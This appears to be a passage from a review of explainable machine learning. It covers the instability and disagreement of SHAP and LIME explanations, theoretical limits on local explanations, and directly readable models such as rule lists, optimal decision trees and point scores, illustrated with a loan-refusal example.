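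But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found widespread instability in the same method. In its example, a neural network confidently predicts that a loan applicant is a bad risk. One run of SHAP gives the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while the next gives savings, checking account and credit history.

The baseline probably explains most of the difference. Hwang and colleagues drew a new set of 100 background cases for each run, while Patel and Conti's group seem to have kept theirs fixed. A lender can make its letters repeatable by fixing the background cases and the random seed, but the reasons it gives an applicant may still depend on which cases it happened to draw. Using a few typical cases as the background also reduced the variation, but Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting explanations could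 differ greatly from those computed with all the training data.

Reruns are most likely to reorder inputs whose contributions are close. Conti and colleagues therefore report the largest k for which the top k inputs have clearly separate values across runs. But this measure doesn't compare the last input in the top k with the one just below it, so the loan list would score 2 even though it is random whether the payment or the debt comes second.

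### Changing the case slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar cases should get similar explanations. For a case x with explanation e(x), they look for the nearby case x′ that changes the explanation most for its distance:

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x: ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. If the inputs are categories, the search considers only cases in the data. L has no ideal value, so it is useful only for comparisons.

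The refused applicant's Shapley values, measured against someone with none of the three problems, are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. For an applicant who differs only in having low debt, they are 0, 0 and 0.20. The explanations are 0.21 apart and the cases are 1 apart, so the ratio is 0.21. No other row of the loan table gives a higher ratio.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on random forests, and several other methods on image networks. Most explanations changed a lot under small changes to the case, and LIME was especially sensitive on images of handwritten digits. In one photograph of a dog, a change almost invisible to people moved the network's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map looked completely different. The tests searched for worst cases, so they don't show how often the problem would affect two ordinary applicants. LIME's scores may also include some of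 the variation that occurs when it is rerun on the same case.

Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the forest, and compared the resulting change in the explanation with the change from a simple rerun. With three bands of equal width, SHAP's contribution for age changed 59 times as much as in a rerun, and LIME's about three times as much. With five or ten bands, LIME's typical change was no larger than its rerun noise.

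The order of the reasons hardly changed in any of these tests, and the top three typically stayed the same. A letter listing three reasons would therefore have looked stable, but a letter stating how much age counted would not. Patel also warns against concluding that SHAP is more fragile than LIME. SHAP's contributions must add up to the score, so they change whenever the score does, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb the change.

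### When the reasons should change

In the loan example, the missed payment's contribution correctly falls from 0.15 to 0 when the debt is low, because the payment matters only alongside high debt. LIME's surrogate with equal weights gives everybody the same three coefficients, so its L is 0, the best possible score. But a rigid surrogate like this can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. For someone whose only problem is a missed payment, it falsely shows the payment raising their risk.

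Anyone can make an explanation more stable in this way. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that for one variant of LIME, L cannot exceed the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the altered copies. Doubling the spread halves this limit, but the explanation then averages over people less like the applicant.

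An explanation can also be stable because it contains almost no information. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, added small random noise to cases from a dataset of 253 malnutrition records from Madagascar. On a scale where 1 means the explanation didn't change, SHAP scored 0.90 and 0.98 on two tree models, and LIME scored 0.70 and 0.66. They think SHAP did better because TreeSHAP doesn't sample. However, the model behind the 0.98 made predictions with such high confidence that in some cases SHAP gave every input a contribution of zero, and explanations that are all zeros match each other.

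Whether an explanation should be steadier than its model depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone tracing an output back to its inputs may want to see the model's erratic behaviour, while someone using the model to understand the world should want only the stable patterns. A refusal letter is closer to the first purpose. If a model refuses people just below an income of 30,000 euros, two applicants a few euros apart should get different explanations. Smoothing out this abrupt change in the letter would hide what may be a good reason to criticise the model.

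To check whether a difference between two cases' explanations is a fault or correctly reflects the model, a checker can run the model on altered copies of both cases. If the alterations affect the model's outputs in the same way for both, but the explanations differ by more than a rerun would produce, the explanation method is at fault. Comparing only the two scores isn't enough, because a model can give two people the same score even when a small change would sharply lower the score of only one of them.

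### Using another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 routinely used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction, not about the exact numbers.

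The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the loan applicant's problems as debt, payment, stay, and another ranks them as stay, debt, payment. (Narrow and equal-weight LIME give these orders if debt ranks above any input it ties with.) According to both methods, all three raise her risk. The first four measures use only the top k inputs, here the top two.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
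|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that is on both lists | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same direction | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen inputs | −0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.33 |

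Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on COMPAS records, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random variation between runs probably explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but this is weak evidence of consistency because any two lists of five inputs out of seven must share at least three. The methods disagreed more on the credit data, which has 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

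LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, was only 0.001.

Much of this disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities, as gradients and Shapley values do. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to interactions between inputs and correlations among them, both of which have appeared in the loan example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore suggests checking that both methods explain the same output with the same inputs, treat missing inputs the same way and use the same baseline before calling a disagreement real. It also suggests measuring the error in each approximation first.

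Practitioners mostly don't work like this. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed and KernelSHAP was one of them, participants chose it 66.7% of the time. In 33% of the answers, they argued that one method was inherently better, for instance because its paper was newer or had more theory. In 32%, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, which selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and only two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

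### Retraining the model

Lenders often have many equally accurate models to choose from. The second loan model, which replaces the product of payment and debt with adviser visits, gives every real borrower the same risk as the first. But under the version of SHAP that breaks correlations between features, with the average case as baseline, the two models share none of their top two reasons (a Jaccard overlap of 0).

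For m retrained models and n inputs, Kendall's W measures how well all the rankings agree:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Each input has a total, which is the sum of its ranks across the models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the models agree on the whole ranking. If three models all rank the debt first but one of them swaps the payment and the short stay, W is 0.78. W alone doesn't show that the models disagree only below first place.

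In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) applied this measure to 100 gradient-boosted models trained on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, and SHAP ranked some inputs consistently across them. The consistency of an input's rank depended on its importance, so one figure for the whole ranking may not show how consistent each reason in a refusal letter is.

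Other results depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), SHAP rankings from retrained models had an average correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) shows, however, that a correlation over the full ranking can overstate agreement. Different types of model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 because they all gave most of the 47 inputs little importance. The average Jaccard overlap of their top five inputs was only 0.44, which is about three shared inputs out of five. When the researchers retrained the same type of model with new seeds, the overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model but 0.38 for a neural network.

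*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), which covers 24 datasets, found that the type of model also mattered. Models that made the same predictions had similar explanations if they were of the same type, but much less similar ones if they were of different types, such as a linear model and a tree-based one. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations than SHAP's own randomness did on small datasets, and less on large ones.

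Correlated inputs probably cause many of these changes, since a model can rely on either one. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes a group of models trained on the Framingham heart data. The two blood pressure readings ranked as the most important inputs in one model and at the bottom in some of the others. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable when inputs are strongly correlated. Across 50 models trained on the same data, it classed the order of 23% of input pairs as unstable.

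If an explanation changes after retraining, the explanation method isn't necessarily at fault, because the old and new models may use different inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different explanations don't prove that the models do. Either way, a refusal letter has to describe the model that made the decision, not a retrained successor.

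### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

A developer looking for bugs can treat disagreement between explanations as a reason to investigate. A bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has an incentive to choose an explanation that leaves no grounds for doing so. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their purpose when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests, because the explainer can choose among many defensible explanations.

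Whoever provides the explanation controls the method, its settings, the model and often the baseline data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give quite different reasons for the same prediction. On German credit data, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations, so a bank could choose the one that suited it without saying anything false. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that explanation providers can also deliberately mislead the tools.

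The argument rests on the claim that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason that could settle which explanation is right. The loan example partly supports this, since its formula doesn't determine how to divide the joint 0.30. But the formula does show that the bank's model uses address history, so an explanation that denies this is false whichever method is used. The explainer therefore has the most freedom in choosing which reasons to mention and how to rank them. A rule that fixed the method in advance would reduce that freedom, though Bordt and colleagues reply that nobody can show one set of choices to be uniquely reasonable. The bank would also still choose the model.

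They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. They call the explanations "useless" in that case. This seems right for a regulator looking at the whole model. An applicant still needs the reasons for her own refusal, but an examiner with the same access could work those out independently.

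### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants could instead pool their decisions and letters and look for inconsistencies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how much data this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar cases where the rule should hold. The auditor cannot query the model, so can test a rule only on other people who happen to fall in its region.

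If λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, the number of decisions the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ. If that region holds one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 decisions would contain about one person to test the rule on, and the auditor would need about 200,000 decisions to find twenty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that with too little data, any auditing procedure will misjudge some combination of model and explanations at least a third of the time. They also gave a procedure that works when the regions are reasonably large.

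The region an explanation covers can become tiny as the number of inputs d grows. In an artificial example with data on three nested spheres, a linear explanation for a case on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. Real credit data may allow much larger regions, and the researchers accept that some rule-based explanations of simple tables can be audited. Larger regions make auditing easier, but they bring back the rigid surrogate's problem of applying one rule to people whom the model treats differently.

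Shapley values don't come with a region or a rule, so this analysis doesn't cover them, and they give a group of applicants even less to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model. Without it, applicants who pool their letters can still find a plain contradiction, such as a stated rule for refusal that also fits someone the bank accepted.

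## When a local explanation can tell you anything

Rudin argues in five steps that every explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. More access and better tests would not fully answer that argument.

1. An explanation is a second model that imitates the opaque one.
2. If it imitated the opaque model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.
3. So an explanation that does not replace the model must be inaccurate for some cases.
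4. A person who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation of any case, even if the two models agree 90% of the time.
5. A person who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the opaque model either.

The first three steps apply to a surrogate meant to cover every case, but not to a statement about a few cases. A counterfactual such as "with low debt you would have got the loan" can be exactly true without making the model redundant.

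The jump from 90% agreement to no trust is most convincing for an applicant who has only a single letter. A developer who checks hundreds of explanations to find bugs can tolerate one in ten being wrong. The last step is the weakest, because a bank can have other grounds for trusting a model, such as years of accurate predictions. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, think such a record is sometimes enough.

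### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates while accepting that a surrogate calculates differently from the opaque model and sometimes gives a different output. He points out that scientists learn a lot from models that are false in these ways. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. A standard explanation of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove complications that would hide the pattern biologists want to see, which is that sharing food benefits the bats in the long run.

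According to Fleisher, LIME simplifies in similar ways. It gives unimportant inputs a weight of zero, so the reader knows to ignore them, and it focuses on small changes, the ones an applicant is most likely to make. A bad surrogate could do all this too, so Fleisher adds that the surrogate must also predict well. He concedes that many current uses may not meet this standard, since different methods give conflicting explanations and people can manipulate them. He claims only that nothing rules out success in principle.

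The gas law is safe to use because physicists know where it fails. At high pressure they switch to a more accurate equation. Knoks and Raleigh agree with Fleisher about the principle, but point out that nobody has this kind of knowledge about an opaque network. Unlike a physicist, who chooses what to leave out of a model, the user of a surrogate doesn't know what it has left out or when that will matter. This is a serious problem for the applicant, but less so for the bank, which can run the network on any case and look for where the surrogate fails.

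Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, suggests testing an explanation by removing any of the inputs it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the decision stays the same. The LIME surrogate that attributes the decision to the adviser visit, rather than to the missed payment and the debt, fits the loan model perfectly. But it fails Sullivan's test, because if the bank removes the applicant's missed payment, which the surrogate treats as irrelevant, she gets the loan.

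Sullivan also describes a harmful simplification. A Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computing time but put too much blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped it. Even a good simplification can mislead people who don't know about it. Most users of the gas law know enough physics to recognise its limits, but someone reading a refusal letter has no comparable knowledge of SHAP.

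### When contributions are no better than a coin flip

Suppose an applicant learns how much her income contributed to her risk score and wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise or lower her risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that knowing the contribution may help her answer this no better than a coin flip would.

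Their theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the difference between her score and the baseline average. Second, if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. The input must vary continuously around her value, with some of the baseline population outside the range she is asking about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to include ones that behave one way near her and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Any rule for guessing the model's behaviour from the contribution then satisfies

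sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity here is the chance that the rule answers "falls" when the risk falls, and specificity is the chance that it answers "rises" when the risk rises. Each is measured on the model in the class that the rule handles worst. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Suppose there are five equally common income bands, and the applicant is in the middle one.

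| Model | Lowest band | Second | Middle (applicant) | Fourth | Highest | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

With a single input, the Shapley value is the applicant's risk minus the average, so it is 0.10 for both models. But moving up one band would cut her risk to 0.30 under Model 1 and raise it to 0.70 under Model 2. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a rich class of models always contains two that give a feature the same contribution but differ in the local behaviour a person wants to know about.

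The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method could still do well on most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages over a simple family, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a case at x = 1 and a range of baselines, the contribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, if a = 1, n = 2, and the baseline is split equally between 0.8 and −0.8, the contribution of x is −0.64, yet a small increase in x raises the output.

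They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image collections. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising or lowering an input by up to 10% of its range gave the higher output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but nobody could have known beforehand when. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

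Their remedy is to skip the contributions and run the model. They calculate that with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is only four times LIME's default number of samples. However, the calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change, because without one the output could spike between any two test cases.

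### What an explanation rules out

Even direct testing, then, relies on some prior knowledge of the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make that knowledge part of the definition of a useful explanation. They begin with all the models the recipient thinks the bank might be using, and her own score rules out some of them. The explanation is useful only if it tells her something more than her score does.

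They call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one further model. This is a very weak requirement. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at the applicant's data point rules out trees that split exactly at the applicant's income, but it doesn't help predict anyone else's score.

To be informative, an explanation must also narrow down the possible predictions for other cases. There must be some chance of drawing a random sample of those cases for which the models consistent with the explanation could give fewer patterns of predictions than were possible without it.

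How much an explanation tells the loan applicant depends on what she already knows. Suppose she knows only that the bank decides from her three yes-or-no inputs. Then 128 possible decision rules would refuse her, and learning that low debt would have got her the loan reduces them to 64. If she also knows that having fewer problems never hurts an applicant, she starts with 19 possible rules, and the same explanation reduces them to five. She can also conclude that everyone with low debt would get the loan, which settles four rows of the table instead of one.

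Incomes and debts in euros are harder, because almost nobody else has the exact figures in the explanation. The table below gives results that Günther and colleagues proved for such inputs. It includes anchors, a 2018 method from Ribeiro and colleagues. An anchor is a rule such as "income under 30,000 and debt over 10,000". Its precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

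| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one of limited steepness | the slope is limited and cannot change too quickly |
| SHAP, breaking correlations | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor, precision of 100% | | the model is a tree of any depth |
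| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or steepness does and the letter gives the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Tiny wiggles in a function can make its gradient uninformative. The functions 0.5x + 0.001·sin(1000x) and 0.5x − 0.001·sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.002, but at x = 0 their slopes are 1.5 and −0.5. A person who cannot rule out such wiggles learns nothing from the slope about cases even slightly different from her own.

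SHAP fails for a less obvious reason. When it breaks the correlations between features, its values depend only on the overall average and on the model's outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If she earns 31,250 euros and owes 8,400, hardly anyone else shares either figure. A deep enough tree could give people who share neither figure any scores with the same overall average without changing her SHAP values. A tree of depth 3 can't do this, because it has at most eight leaves and therefore at most eight different scores.

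Günther and colleagues found the same failure even for models that add up one tree per input, so an explanation can be faithful and still be uninformative. For these models, SHAP correctly gives how much each input value contributed compared with the average. But if the trees can be of any depth, you can't infer anything certain about an income of 31,300 from the contribution of an income of 31,250.

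A perfect anchor and a guaranteed nearest counterfactual avoid the problem because each establishes the model's decision for a whole region. If the nearest accepted case is a certain distance from an applicant, the model refuses everyone closer than that. Günther and colleagues note that practical search methods don't guarantee the nearest case, so the counterfactual in a real refusal letter usually comes without that guarantee.

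Explanations that are uninformative individually remain uninformative when you collect any finite number of them, except for anchors whose regions overlap.

### Before relying on an explanation

These theorems are less informative about the models lenders train. They concern what a person can conclude with certainty when every model in the class is possible, but training does not pick models from a class at random. If training rarely produces models with wild jumps, an explanation may be a good guide most of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues say their theory does not settle whether this is so. Their experiments are evidence against relying on SHAP and integrated gradients for questions about local changes, but the experiments used neural networks, not the boosted trees common in lending.

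A real model also has a finite size, though knowing the size may not help much. A sum of 300 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 900, and because that depth is limited, SHAP counts as informative. But the proof shows a difference only for samples of about 2⁹⁰⁰ cases, far more than any bank will ever have. Günther and colleagues stress that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative isn't enough, and their definition doesn't measure how much a person learns.

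In practice, anyone who receives an explanation needs to know what the lender can say about the model's form, such as whether the risk can ever fall as debt rises and whether there is a limit on how sharply a small change in income can move the score. Günther and colleagues point out that such limits help only if the recipient knows about them, so the letter has to state them.

Suppose a bank's letter tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a debt of 8,000 euros. On its own, this statement covers only that figure. If the bank has built the model so that lower debt never raises the predicted risk, it also covers every lower figure, provided nothing else about her changes. If the model lacks that constraint, the bank could examine its behaviour over the whole range and report the result.

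Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. In their theorems, "simple" means limits on how quickly or how often the output can change, and a model can meet those limits without being readable. For example, a sum of 300 trees is too long for anyone to follow, even if its predicted risk never falls as debt rises.

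## Building a model that can be read directly

Before fitting anything, the builders of a readable model have to decide what readers should be able to do with it. They then search only among models that allow those uses.

### The order of work

Building a readable model usually starts with defining "readable." Ustun and Rudin (2016) helped build a seizure score for Massachusetts General Hospital, which they describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. Neurologists there monitor brain-injury patients by EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and wanted to estimate each patient's risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours. For them, a readable score was one with a few points they could add up quickly, in which a past seizure could not lower the estimated risk. Other fields need other definitions, and Rudin argues that no single one could serve them all. For example, a loan model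 is readable if it uses a short list of inputs, but a radiologist could learn nothing from a short list of pixels.

The dataset contained 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 inputs per patient, mostly EEG patterns that neurologists are already trained to recognise. For a later version of the model, the doctors allowed only four inputs and at most two frequency thresholds per pattern, because each threshold was one more thing to check.

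The builders then chose a point score as the model's form and had software search only among scores that met every demand. The search for the stricter version took under 20 minutes and found the best score those demands allowed. The doctors could therefore see how much their demands reduced the model's performance. If a model fitted by rule of thumb performs badly, nobody can tell whether the demands were too strict or the fitting was poor.

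After fitting, somebody has to read the model, correct the data and refit the model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, partly because it exposed false assumptions about how the data had been generated. A bank might similarly discover that every borrower with a blank moving date is recorded as having just moved.

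### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. Rudin prints this one, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
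4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but his age and record meet the second, so the list predicts an arrest. A woman of 19 with three prior offences fails the first rule because of her sex, the second because of her age and the third because it requires at least four offences, so the list predicts no arrest. Being readable doesn't make the list fair, but anyone can easily see that it would have predicted an arrest for a man with the same age and record, and a court may well object to that.

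The list comes from CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran on ProPublica's data from Broward County. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The final "otherwise" doesn't count as a rule. With λ = 0.01, each extra rule adds the same penalty as misclassifying 1% of the cases. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a fourth rule would have to correct at least 100 predictions to be worth adding.

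Checking every list is infeasible, because five of 100 candidate conditions can be arranged in about nine billion ways. CORELS builds its lists from the top and discards most of them unfinished. It can do this because the first rule that fits a person determines their prediction, so later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes. The mistakes made so far, plus λ for each rule so far, are therefore a lower bound on the total for every list that begins the same way.

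Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete list found so far scores 0.30. An unfinished list has three rules that misclassify 28% of the cases. Its lower bound is 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31, so CORELS drops it along with every longer list that starts with it. If the three rules misclassified 26.5%, the bound would be 0.295 and the list itself could still score below 0.30. But a fourth rule would raise the bound to 0.305, so CORELS would not extend it.

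Other bounds cut the search further. A rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases can never reduce the error enough to offset its penalty, and no list of more than 30 rules can beat 0.30. Lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so CORELS continues only with the most accurate order. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of reasonable size without this last step.

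When no candidates remain, this proves that no other list scores lower than the best one found. CORELS usually finds that list in seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data and the conditions supplied beforehand, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new people.

### Trees, and too many rules

A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to the end of a branch, called a leaf, which gives the prediction. The objective is the same, except that size usually means the number of leaves.

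Suppose the bank wants a tree that reproduces the eight decisions in the loan table. The tree needs four leaves. It checks for the missed payment, then the debt, then the short stay, and refuses only people with all three. If every row counts equally, this tree makes no errors and has an objective value of 4λ. A single leaf that lends to everyone gets one row in eight wrong and has a value of 0.125 + λ. At λ = 0.01, the full tree has the lower value, 0.04 against 0.135. At λ = 0.05, the single leaf has the lower value, 0.175 against 0.20, so the "optimal" model never refuses anyone. A heavy penalty keeps a model short, but it can also remove the branches that separate a small group of cases from the rest.

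The first two questions in this tree don't improve accuracy by themselves, because lending remains the best guess until the third. Traditional tree software is greedy, meaning it picks the question that looks best at each point and never revisits that choice. It usually judges questions by a subtler measure than accuracy, so it could still build this small tree, but on real data it can easily choose a poor sequence of questions. Rudin warns that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

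A long rule list is hard to read even if each rule is simple, because the fortieth rule applies only to people whom the first 39 didn't cover. In Rudin's loan model, by contrast, any one condition was enough for a refusal, so an applicant who met one could ignore the rest.

Searching for the best tree used to be very slow. With 20 yes-or-no inputs and up to four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) found that greedy choices are most harmful near the top of a tree. Its method, SPLIT, searches all combinations of the first few questions, assuming greedy choices below them, and then replaces the greedy parts with the best possible ones. On bicycle-rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, while an exact method took about 1,000. A faster variant took about one second in most runs.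 Both SPLIT and the variant produced trees nearly as good as the exact method's.

### Letting experts choose the tree

Many different trees often fit the data almost equally well. Software can now list these trees, known together as a Rashomon set, for experts to choose from. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an exact method that produces the trees in order of quality, so the user can stop it at any point. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method, PRAXIS, that isn't guaranteed to find every tree. For each possible question, PRAXIS quickly builds one good tree below it and drops the question if even that tree scores too badly.

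The table gives running times for trees with at most five questions in a row and λ = 0.02. The methods searched for every tree whose objective was within 3% of the best, so if the best tree scored 0.200, the limit would be 0.206. RESPLIT is an earlier approximate method from Babbar and colleagues.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no inputs | PRAXIS | SORTeD (exact) | RESPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
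| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 7 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Home-equity credit | 2,502 | 65 | 0.4 seconds | 52 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 18 hours | 39 minutes |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 34 hours | 43 minutes |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | 50 minutes | did not finish | 37 hours |

On 22 datasets where the full set was known, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. The speed matters because experts often can't state all their preferences until they see a model that violates one. A credit officer could reject the first tree for using address history and have the software pick out the trees that don't, without refitting.

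PRAXIS needs yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to turn a number such as income into questions like "under 30,000 euros?" before the search starts. A poor choice of cut-offs can exclude the best trees. *ArborEnum* (2026) lists good trees using the original numbers instead. Its search is exact on many datasets, and its approximate versions for harder datasets have a median speedup of 270 times.

A lender could also search the list for the tree that is easiest to defend. This is less worrying than choosing among explanations of an opaque model, because the lender must then use the tree it picked to make its decisions.

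### Point scores

Point scores are older than machine learning. Rudin traces them to a 1928 model that raised people's predicted risk of violating parole for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

RiskSLIM, the method behind the seizure score, chooses the points by minimising

average of log(1 + exp(−y·s)) + C₀ × number of inputs with non-zero points

where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d·x_d. Each b must be a whole number, for example between −5 and 5 (the starting value b₀ usually gets a wider range). The outcome y is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, so the first term is large when the score is confidently wrong. C₀ is the price of another input, as λ is in CORELS. The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

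The first version of the seizure score has six items.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern faster than 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity on top | 1 |
| Prior seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient with prior seizures, epileptiform discharges and brief rhythmic discharges has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points. The starting value implied by the printed risks is −3, so s = 1 and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Without the brief rhythmic discharges, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%, so a doctor who doubts that finding can see how much it changes the prediction.

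The traditional way to get whole-number coefficients is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round the results. Rounding can fail badly, as Ustun and Rudin show with data on telephone sales calls. Every coefficient except the intercept became zero, so every customer had a predicted risk of 11.9%. The predictions looked well calibrated, because 11.3% of the customers had opened an account, but they couldn't be used to tell customers apart. Multiplying the coefficients before rounding avoids the zeros but makes the predictions too extreme. Tripling a score s from 1 to 3, for instance, raises the predicted risk from 73% to 95%.

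RiskSLIM avoids rounding by searching the whole numbers directly. It replaces the curved error function with straight lines that never lie above it and are much easier to minimise, adding more lines as it finds promising scores. It also divides up the possible points and discards any region whose lower bound is worse than the best value found so far. Given 20 minutes on each of six datasets, it proved its answer optimal on two. On spam emails, the true minimum could still have been up to 27.8% below the best value it found.

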